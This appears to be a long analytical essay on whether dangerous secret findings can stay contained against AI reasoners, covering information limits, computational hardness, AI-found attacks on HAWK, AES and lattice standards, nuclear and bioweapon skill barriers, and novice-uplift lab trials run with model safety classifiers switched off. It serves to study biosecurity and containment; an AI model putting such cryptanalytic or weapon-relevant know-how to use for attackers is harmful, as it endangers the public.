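Suppose the public record narrows a question down to 1,000 equally likely answers. Identifying the right one takes log₂(1,000), or about 10, bits of information, and an experiment with a yes-or-no result supplies at most one bit. Nine such experiments have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of results, which is too few to distinguish 1,000 answers, while ten have 1,024. An outsider therefore needs at least ten experiments to be sure of the answer, even with superhuman reasoning.

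A good reasoner still saves much work by choosing experiments that divide the list of candidates evenly. Testing one candidate at a time takes about 500 tests on average.

| Kind of experiment | Bits from each | Experiments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests a single candidate | About 0.01 at first | About 500 on average |
| Splits the list in half | 1 | 10 |
| Splits it in half, but gives the wrong result one time in ten | 0.53 | 19 or more |
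| Has 32 distinguishable results | 5 | 2 |

The outsider can move from the first row to the second with better reasoning, and from the second to the fourth with better instruments, but neither reduces the number to zero.

The outsider could also guess, with one chance in 1,000 of being right. The usefulness of guessing depends on how hard it is to check a guess. If a computer can check each answer against published facts, the outsider can test all 1,000 in moments, so the answer could be found from public knowledge after all. If checking means building something and seeing whether it works, every check is an experiment, and not everyone has the laboratory or the skill to run it.

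### Three frames of a falling apple

People disagree about how much a powerful enough mind could learn from very little data. In *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second to an Earth where the average IQ is 140. After about seven weeks, people have received a complete picture from another universe, and the next one arrives ten years later. By the fifth picture, their physicists understand that universe well enough to predict roughly what they will see. Yudkowsky concludes that human scientists use only a tiny part of the information in their data, and that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple.

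Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But he argues that this limit is far higher than people imagine, and simple arithmetic seems to support him. An uncompressed colour photograph with a million pixels takes up 24 million bits, while the basic laws of physics might fit into a few thousand.

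But most of those 24 million bits have nothing to do with gravity. In a 2023 reply, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, argued that a few frames are consistent with too many theories. The apple might be falling because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or because the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. An observer who explains the fall by masses attracting each other has to assume an enormous unseen mass outside the picture, which makes Newton's theory look worse than its rivals. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other, because the attraction between them is about two trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze.

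More video frames of a falling object soon stop helping, because the two-thousandth shows the same steady acceleration as the twentieth. To measure the pull between two objects on Earth, Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus with a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out draughts. The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's post were computer graphics made without any law of gravity, as titotal revealed near the end, so a mind that had confidently inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

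Part of the disagreement is about what Yudkowsky claimed. He wrote only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, perhaps behind Newton's theory, but titotal takes him to mean that it would think general relativity fairly likely. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because the accelerating spaceship, one of titotal's own rival explanations, is close to the idea that led Einstein to his theory. A mind that listed every explanation of the falling apple might well reach general relativity. But it would still need data to establish which explanation was right, just as the outsider in the example above needs ten experiments even though the right answer is on the list from the beginning.

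Someone trying to rederive a secret has the whole public record, including general relativity. titotal acknowledges that they would not have to start from three frames of video. Yudkowsky also argues that people may have missed a lot of the information in that record, which is the more useful point for containment. Experts judge whether a question needs new data by what they can get out of the existing data, so if he is right, some findings they think need new data could be derived from what is already public. titotal's argument sets a limit on this, because some measurements were never made and some instruments could not have detected the relevant effect.

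An outsider who knows the laws of physics still has to calculate what follows from them. One sodium-chlorine pair in table salt has 28 electrons. If we divide the space around it coarsely, into ten steps in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions. Because the electrons affect one another, an exact quantum description needs a number for every combination of positions, which is 1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations instead, and these can be badly wrong for some properties. In those cases it is often easier to make the substance and measure it, even though the laws of physics determine the result.

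There may be shortcuts that nobody has found yet. Wolfram argues in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that even when the only general way to learn what a system will do is to run it, the system always contains "pockets of computational reducibility", where a simpler calculation can jump ahead. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. Someone without the computing power to work out every step can learn to recognise the moving shapes that form and predict where they will go. But even if some shortcuts exist, there may not be one for the property an outsider wants to know.

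### How well do people and models use their data?

In 2022 readers of the online forum LessWrong tried a small version of Yudkowsky's story. The organiser published a file of numbers without saying what had produced it, and the readers worked out the short program behind it in two days. Each number depended in a simple way on one or two earlier ones. For the sequel, *Challenge*, the author used a program of similar length that took nearly ten minutes to run, and would have been "shocked" if anyone had solved it. Both files had low Kolmogorov complexity, so the second one's difficulty did not come from the amount of information needed to describe it.

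Models can also miss a law that their data contain. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the transformer that predicted planetary orbits without finding the law of gravity had trained on as many as 20 billion tokens. Those data gave the planets' positions over time, from which one can calculate their accelerations and so the force on them.

Two tests let models collect their own data in worlds with unfamiliar physics. One, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), has 22 simulated worlds, some with invisible particles or forces that change over time. The model released test particles, saw their slightly blurred tracks, and had to produce both a working formula and a correct explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26 per cent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five. GPT-5.5 passed 22 per cent on a single attempt, compared with about 1 per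 cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.4.

Wiemann and colleagues blame the failures mainly on too little experimentation. In one case, a model never noticed that a force varied over time because it had measured at too few moments. Both leading models did better when they chose their own experiments than when a computer placed the particles at random. After about four rounds, GPT-5.5 stopped improving its explanations and only refined its numbers, while Claude kept revising its theory.

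Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, made the task harder by not telling the models that there was anything to discover. They put 12 models in virtual rooms where one law of physics was different. In one room, a red ball drifted north unless someone had recently pushed or thrown an object. When the ball started moving again after a pause, GPT-6 Astra dropped its planned experiment and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash carried on with its plan after a similar restart. Overall, GPT-6 Astra established the hidden law in about 17 per cent of its runs, and the other 11 models never did.

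The figure fell to 5 per cent when GPT-6 Astra could not build its own apparatus, and rose to 29 per cent when it was told to look for an altered law and given a clue. Allowing it five times as many turns didn't help, because it usually stopped after about 40. Like the superintelligence with the webcam, Claude Opus 5 reached correct hypotheses without enough evidence to justify them. It named the correct law as often as GPT-6 Astra established one, but none of its reports had adequate experimental support.

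These models were far from the theoretical limit. They wasted experiments and stopped while questions were still open, so a data-bound secret is currently better protected than a count of its missing bits suggests. The jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is a reason to doubt that this extra protection will last.

### A cipher, a bomb and a virus

Finding a weakness in one company's security chip can require new data, unlike finding the mathematical weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding. The chip's weakness may depend on an unpublished design or on a fault that occurs only in certain batches, so an outsider would have to get a chip and test it.

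An encrypted message can fall into either category. Many ciphers use a 128-bit key. A short program can try all 2¹²⁸ keys, and unless the message is very short, almost certainly only one of them will produce sensible text. Anyone who has intercepted the message therefore has enough information to read it, and only the amount of computation the search requires protects it. Bennett describes such systems as computationally secure but insecure in terms of information. With a one-time pad, the sender uses a random key as long as the message and never uses it again. Every possible message of that length fits the intercepted text equally well. If both parties destroy the key and all unencrypted copies of the message, no future reasoner can recover the message.

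At first, finding out whether an atomic bomb was possible required new data. When Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, he needed an element whose atoms would release more neutrons than it took to split them, and he could not work out from the physics of the time whether one existed. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. Within a few months, physicists in Paris and New York had measured the neutrons it released and found more than one for each split atom. Once they published, others could infer that a chain reaction was probably possible.

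By the 1960s the Livermore team could design a fission bomb from published sources, but they could not design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test. Designers can therefore derive the basic idea of a weapon from public knowledge and still need data to know whether a particular design works. When another country announces a successful test, they get part of that data, because they learn that some design works.

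Biology has more findings that depend on historical accident. In 2013, for example, researchers withheld the sequence of a toxin that one strain of bacteria happened to carry. A reasoner could have guessed parts of the sequence from related toxins, but could not have derived the rest from published work.

How easily an animal virus would spread among people is a harder case. It depends partly on the virus's structure, and better models may predict that part. It also depends on factors such as people's remaining immunity from earlier infections, which nobody has measured completely. Published data on related viruses might narrow the possibilities from 1,000 to 50, but an outsider would still need between five and six bits of information to identify the right one.

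### How the line moves

A finding can become derivation-bound without anyone leaking it or even thinking about it. Adding to the public record can't make K(x|P) noticeably larger, because a program can ignore the extra material, and often makes it smaller. If a new dataset rules out all but 30 of the 1,000 answers, the outsider needs five experiments instead of ten. The neutron measurements of 1939, for example, supplied data that Szilard had lacked in 1933. A hint from the holder can narrow the answers in the same way.

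Protein structures show how quickly a finding that once needed new data can become predictable from public data. By 2021 laboratories had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, often after months or years of work on a single one. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on these public data. In a blind test on unpublished structures, its typical error was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's error was nearly three times as large. In 2022 the company published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. In 2015 finding a protein's shape usually required an experiment, but by 2022 people could often look up a good prediction.

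Many of these shapes could in principle have been derived without measurement, because a protein's sequence and the laws of physics largely determine how it folds. But the exact calculation was infeasible, so people had to measure them. AlphaFold learned a shortcut from the 100,000 known structures. Its predictions vary in reliability, though, and a protein's shape doesn't reveal everything it does in a living body, so questions about the protein's effects may still need experiments.

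If a secret finding can't be rederived without new data, keeping it secret depends on what other people choose to measure. Those people usually don't know the secret exists, and its holder may not recognise in advance which dataset will reveal it. Withholding such datasets would be one response, but it would also deprive everyone else of them.

Some secrets cannot be rederived. Yudkowsky notes that data carry no information about a quantity with which they have no correlation, so no survey of nature will reveal a private list of die rolls or a destroyed one-time pad. Few dangerous findings are secrets of this kind. A weapon or a pathogen is dangerous because of how matter and living things behave, and other people can measure that behavior for their own reasons.

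## Could some findings be too costly to compute even for a superhuman reasoner?

Some findings follow from public knowledge, but only through a computation too long for anyone to finish. Recovering two large primes from their product is an example. A superhuman reasoner would have to carry out the same steps unless it found a shortcut. If no shortcut exists, the amount of computing required protects the finding, however clever the reasoner is.

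### Harder to find than to check

The logic problem 3-SAT shows how much harder finding an answer can be than checking one. The task is to find out whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition has at most three parts, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With 100 variables and a few hundred conditions, a person could check a proposed choice by hand in an hour. Trying every choice always gives the answer, as *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains, but it takes up to 2ⁿ steps for n variables. For 100 variables, a computer that tried a billion choices a second would need about 40 trillion years.

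Computer scientists call a problem tractable if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. P is the class of all such problems. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would yield one for every problem in NP, so 3-SAT is as hard as any of them.

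The search for a reasonably short proof of a theorem also belongs to NP, because a program can check a formal proof line by line. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls an old joke that whoever proved P = NP would win all seven Millennium Prizes, by using the result to solve the other six problems. If P = NP and the algorithm were fast in practice, an outsider could find almost any derivation short enough to check, and few secrets protected only by the difficulty of deriving them would be safe.

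Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. If they are right, every fast program fails on some 3-SAT problems, but those problems might be rare. Factoring illustrates the difference between the worst case and the typical case. About 77 per cent of whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so anyone can find a factor of a typical number in seconds. Products of two large primes are much harder to factor, which is why cryptographers use them.

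Cryptographers need one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse for nearly every input. Multiplying 83 by 97 takes one line of arithmetic, but recovering those two primes from 8,051 takes 23 divisions if one tries the primes in order, and the gap widens rapidly as the numbers grow. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP would not by itself guarantee that one-way functions exist, since the hard cases might be too rare to use.

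The definitions of P and NP describe how the computation required grows with problem size across an infinite family of problems. A secret finding is a single answer, so even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that any particular secret is too hard to rederive.

### What the first discovery cost

There is reason to doubt that computational hardness can protect a contained finding at all, because somebody has already found it. If people reached it by reasoning, with limited time and ordinary computers, an AI system that reasons at least as well should need no more effort than they did. Hardness might prevent anyone from ever discovering some dangerous technology, but then there would be no finding to contain.

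The effort spent on some findings is on record. The Livermore physicists designed their bomb in about three person-years. Anthropic states in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that Claude found the core of the algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. At an assumed price of $100 per million tokens, that would cost $1,400.

The first discoverer may have been lucky, though. Suppose an attempt costs $1,400 and has one chance in 1,000 of success. A group that succeeds on its first attempt pays $1,400, but the next group should expect to pay $1.4 million. AI still fails often enough for this to matter. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, but its AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

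Luck on that scale usually means that many others tried and failed. If 1,000 teams worked on a problem and one solved it, their combined effort is a better guide to the cost of finding the answer again than the successful team's effort alone, though it is still limited. A 13-fold fall in costs each year would offset a 1,000-fold increase in about 2.7 years.

Findings that require brute-force search are a more lasting exception. A government might discover something by running a $1 billion computer through every possibility for a year. If there is no pattern to exploit, better reasoning does not shorten the search, and an outsider has to wait for raw computing to get cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same search would cost $100,000 after about 27 years. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search was also far beyond most groups' means, since it used 10,000 agents for 88 hours,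 or about a century of work for one agent. But those agents were reasoning, and the price of AI reasoning at a given level has fallen much faster than by half every two years.

The argument also fails for findings that came from measurements, because an outsider without the data cannot repeat the reasoning. It fails too when the holder started from the answer. Someone who picks two primes and multiplies them never has to factor the product, so the holder's effort doesn't show how much work an outsider would need to do. A designer could similarly plant a hidden weakness in a cipher. Such secrets can last as long as the underlying problem stays hard, but people invent them, whereas a weapon works because of facts that others can discover.

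### Hardness that nobody has proved

Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that researchers lacked the tools to prove strong limits on how fast programs can solve such problems, so they relied on assumptions. He conceded that some of these assumptions were too strong to be completely confident in, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

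The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was one of the most useful hardness assumptions. It holds that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some problems with n variables. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which would still be true if the best method took 2^√n steps. Under a stronger version, SETH, roughly no method can do much better than trying every assignment of values to the variables as the clauses get longer. Researchers based hundreds of other hardness results on the two hypotheses.

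Both hypotheses fell in October 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models separately found algorithms that solve 3-SAT in

2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)

steps, apart from smaller factors, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n. That makes the algorithm subexponential, but the term covers a huge range of running times. The table sets C to 1, which is far too generous, and uses logarithms to base 2. The figure for the best earlier method comes from *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page in a catalogue of open problems.

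| Running time | Steps for n = 1,000 | Steps for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, n³ | 2³⁰ | 2⁶⁰ |
| Quasi-polynomial, n^(log n) | 2⁹⁹ | 2³⁹⁷ |
| Subexponential, 2^√n | 2³² | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Subexponential, new 3-SAT formula with C = 1 | 2^1,051 | 2^967,000 |
| Exponential, best earlier 3-SAT method | 2^386 | 2^386,000 |
| Exponential, trying every choice | 2^1,000 | 2^1,000,000 |

Even with C = 1, the new formula would not beat the earlier method until a problem had more than 2⁵⁰⁰ variables, and the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The real algorithms are worse, and Szeider calculated that OpenAI's amounts to trying every choice on any problem that fits in a computer's memory. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's algorithm and found that it would start to beat the earlier method at about 2⁴²⁰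 conditions, in the favourable case of one condition per variable. He also proved that no algorithm built on the same plan can do so on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so better constants alone won't make it usable.

The refutation doesn't extend to every problem in NP. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow notes that it brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, where finding the shortest route through n cities takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears. He also notes that results which assumed the two hypotheses may still be true, although the hypotheses no longer support them.

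An older conjecture can restore much of that support. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed that no algorithm can solve satisfiability problems of length L in 2^(L^c) steps for any c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms do not contradict this. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves that many of the old hardness results still hold under this conjecture, with only a tiny loss in the exponent.

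The refutation matters for containment mainly because of what people had believed and why. Shortly afterwards, Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on three conjectures he believed, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis. His first reason for believing each was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence. He reports in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that all three were false.

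One of the others concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the fastest known method took about n² steps, and Anthropic's takes about n^1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1 per cent of the steps, before counting overheads. So Gasarch was wrong about the exact limits but, as far as anyone knows, nearly right about how hard the problems are in practice.

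Results from AI mathematics also suggest that some problems are hard to compute. OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate answers to certain problems are hard to find if P ≠ NP. The later proofs of VP ≠ VNP established a form of hardness without that assumption. P versus NP remains open. Fortnow wrote in early November that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, though he still thought P versus NP needed techniques that AI would not find on its own.

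### Two attacks on lattices

The attack on HAWK came much closer to practical use. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for an American standard. Its security depends on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Experts had reviewed HAWK for years when Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* that the attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. Key strength is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving 128 bits to 64 would reduce that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

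SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovered a key from HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version its designers had set as a challenge, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The full-strength versions remained infeasible to break. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, explains that the attack still takes exponential time and that doubling the key size would in theory repair the scheme. But longer keys would undermine HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction, and its designers withdrew it from the competition, according to *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse* on the French site Developpez.com.

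The attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, which was what worried Green most. It extended well-known tools that nobody had put together in this way. The years of review had therefore given HAWK's designers too much confidence.

HAWK also shows that an attack can be much easier to discover than to run. Finding the attack cost about $100,000, but running it against full-strength HAWK would take an exponential amount of computing. If Anthropic had kept the method secret, only the cost of discovery would have kept others from rediscovering it. The same is true of the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding, even if they are expensive to exploit.

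AES, which cryptographers have studied for much longer, held up better. Claude's attack on seven of its ten rounds was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, which reduces the security of that shortened version by roughly 8 to 10 bits. The attack still needed an impractical amount of encrypted data, and it did not affect the full cipher. A long record of failed attacks is therefore some evidence that a cipher is hard to break, especially when many skilled people have tried.

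In November, Anthropic published its other lattice attack, which concerns two standards that organisations are already adopting. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both depend on a problem called learning with errors. School algebra can solve a large set of exact equations quickly, but if someone adds a small random error to each equation, every known method becomes impractically slow once there are hundreds of unknowns. To keep the keys short, the standards use structured equations, in which a whole block consists of rearranged copies of a single row. This repetition also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

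If n is the size of each block and k measures the number of blocks, the attack takes about

n^(poly(k) · log n)

steps on a quantum computer, according to CIRG, where poly(k) is a polynomial in k. For a fixed k this is quasi-polynomial, so the cost grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep n at 256 and increase k when they need more security. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes an update in which Aaronson stresses that the cost grows exponentially with a polynomial in k. The threat to real systems might therefore depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part.

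With n = 256 and base-2 logarithms, n^(log n) is only 2⁶⁴, a number of operations that a large enough machine could perform. But the factor poly(k) and the constants omitted from the formula multiply the exponent, so CIRG's estimate for the weakest settings is far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan (2026) likewise concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

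The attack may become more practical. CIRG expects improvements soon, though it is unsure whether they will make real systems easier to break. Aaronson notes that researchers very often improve such constants. Years earlier, he had asked why the standards should "dance on the ledge" by using structured lattices when unstructured ones needed only longer keys. Anthropic itself said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes.

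Anthropic also looked for better attacks on unstructured lattices and found none, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind these lattices. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. It wants AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which cryptographic systems resisted attack, and how much effort they spent on each. Such records would measure hardness better than the impression that experts have tried and failed, but they would apply only to the models that made the attempt.

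### Does nature produce hard problems?

Cryptographers look for hard problems and discard those that turn out to be easy, but nobody selected the problems behind weapons or diseases this way. An outsider who wants a dangerous result can also use any that works, and will naturally look for the easiest, whereas a codebreaker must recover one particular key. Route planners have the same freedom with the travelling salesman problem. Finding the shortest route through n cities can take about 2ⁿ steps, but programs quickly find routes that are nearly as short, and those are usually good enough.

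Fortnow thinks that computational hardness now prevents very little outside cryptography. He uses the name "Optiland" for a world that has most of the benefits of P = NP but where codes remain secure, and asks what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they cannot already do. Ordinary 3-SAT programs, for example, solve many large practical problems even though their worst-case running time is exponential. Still, people mostly notice the problems that their tools can solve, so Fortnow's difficulty in thinking of other uses may partly reflect where people have looked.

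Simulating quantum systems is the best candidate for a naturally occurring problem that is too hard to compute. As with the electrons in table salt, each added particle multiplies the amount of data in an exact description. Even 103 particles with only two states each can need 2¹⁰³ numbers, or about 10³¹, far more than any computer can store. If the danger of some material depended on a system like this, an AI running on ordinary computers might be unable to predict that danger from known physics, however well it reasoned.

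Physicists have built systems whose behavior seems this hard to compute. In *Updates!*, Aaronson describes an experiment in which a team used a processor with 103 qubits, the quantum version of bits, to measure how information scrambles among many interacting particles. The team reported a verifiable speedup over the best classical methods. A Chinese team sent 3,050 photons through an optical network and reported beating all existing simulations of one major type, but directly checking the photon experiment's output takes an ordinary computer exponential time. A better simulation method could also overturn either result, since nobody has proved that none exists.

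These physicists, like cryptographers, chose their systems to be hard. Ordinary matter is often easier to predict, because most particles strongly affect only their neighbours and approximations work well. Computer scientists showed in the 1990s that protein folding is NP-hard even in simplified models, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP. Yet many natural proteins fold within seconds, and AlphaFold learned to predict most of their shapes well. Evolution had favoured proteins that fold reliably, so biologists did not need to solve the worst cases.

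Physics gives a more general reason to think that natural hardness offers limited protection. A weapon or pathogen has to do its damage in a reasonable time, so the physical process behind it must be reasonably quick. As far as physicists know, a large quantum computer could simulate any such process without an exponential slowdown. If so, the hardness of simulating quantum systems protects secrets only until outsiders have such machines. Searching for the right design might still take far too long, even on a quantum computer, but in that case whoever holds the secret must have found the design through luck, brute force or experiment.

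Outsiders with a laboratory may not need a quantum computer either, since they can measure what they cannot calculate.

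## Do experiments and practical skill still stand between a finding and its use?

Outsiders who want to measure what they cannot calculate need a laboratory, the right materials and someone who can do the work. They usually need the same things to turn a finding into something dangerous, so little harm may follow even if secrecy fails.

An outsider has to run experiments to obtain a data-bound finding. Once the finding is known, using it can still require tacit skill, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down, so even full instructions do not supply it. Someone with both the instructions and the skill may still be unable to get the materials or equipment. AI affects some of these barriers much more than others.

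### Skill that dies with its holders

The sociologists of science MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented", in a qualified sense. They accept that textbook physics would survive disarmament, but weapons designers also have know-how that exists only in people. If the designers trained no successors, that know-how would die with them, and anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent much of it.

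Mackenzie and Spinardi's best evidence, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, is how long it took to copy the first bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it. Excellent physicists with Stalin's full support still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

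Skill accounts for only part of those delays, since the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war. The Livermore newcomers later produced a design on paper without any of the secret know-how. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. Their argument is stronger for advanced weapons. American designers told them that even programs of up to a million lines did not replace human judgement, and the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers left. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) accordingly includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

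Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that skill matters even more for biological weapons. She interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she describes a Soviet facility where leading virologists spent about five years learning weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. Scientists from the American programme told her they had needed about two decades. She says experience with one organism transfers poorly to another, so a group that fails and switches has to start again. Several of the veterans first told her that terrorists could easily make such a weapon, but changed their minds when she asked them to go through the stages one by one.

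These programmes may be a poor guide to what a small, competent group could do now, because they were trying to build military weapons and were badly run. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), Lynn Eden summarises the book's account of rigid planning, political interference and secrecy on the Soviet side, and of poor coordination and low priority on the American side. Eden also asks whether the argument will still hold for gene editing and similar tools. George Mason University (2024) reports that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's answer for AI is that people will need new expertise to deal with the problems new tools create.

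### Weeks or years?

Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think this literature overstates the barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. By their estimates, a beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably and recognise the usual failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years.

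Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest kinds of misuse require only the easier skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's veterans evidently disagreed after going through the details. Neither side can responsibly publish the details that would settle the matter.

Permanent containment, though, also has to hold against people with training. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022 alone, and many of those graduates already have the basic skills. Unlike the skills of bomb design, these will not die out, because medicine and industry keep teaching them. Lack of skill therefore stops most people, but not all, from using a dangerous biological finding.

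### Two trials with beginners

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI can supply the missing skill. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to carry out a common three-day exercise with bacteria. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it.

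With so few people, that difference is weak evidence that AI helped. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. Some participants found the AI's answers so long that reading them slowed their work. An earlier version that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

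A much larger trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked on five tasks that together represent the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use AI.

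AI made no statistically significant difference on the main measure, which was completing the core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). No single task showed a statistically significant difference either. The closest was growing human cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. Among participants who attended nearly every session, that gap was significant (79.7 against 62.5 per cent). People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or reduced the chance of success.

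A null result from this trial is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, because so few of them completed the core sequence. If AI had doubled the odds of completing it, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Experts and professional forecasters surveyed for a companion study had expected 12 per cent to finish without AI and 27 per cent with it, so they overestimated both the beginners and the models. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and those with AI found the models less helpful at the end than they had in the second week.

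Tacit skill doesn't fully explain these results. Specialists had expected cell culture, which requires sterile technique and judgements by eye, to depend on it most, yet more than half of the beginners managed that task without any AI. Far more of them failed at a task that began with choosing, on paper, the right pieces of DNA to join.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the AI group's transcripts and notebooks to find out what went wrong. Sixty participants had got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from the models. Only 29 had a plan for their last attempt that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 21 per cent of the 56 originally counted as correct and 41 per cent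 of the 29 with a workable plan.

The higher figure may overstate the beginners' practical skill, because people who saw through bad advice were probably more able in other ways too. And 17 of the 29 failed even with a workable plan. Mak also co-wrote the SecureBio article that calls the barrier a myth. Still, the reanalysis attributes a good part of the failure to work at the computer rather than at the bench, and computer work is where AI improves fastest. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better.

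The results are already very different for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI beat beginners with only the internet on seven of eight sets of biology tasks, and beat experts on three of the four sets that experts also took. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models working alone often did better than the beginners who used them.

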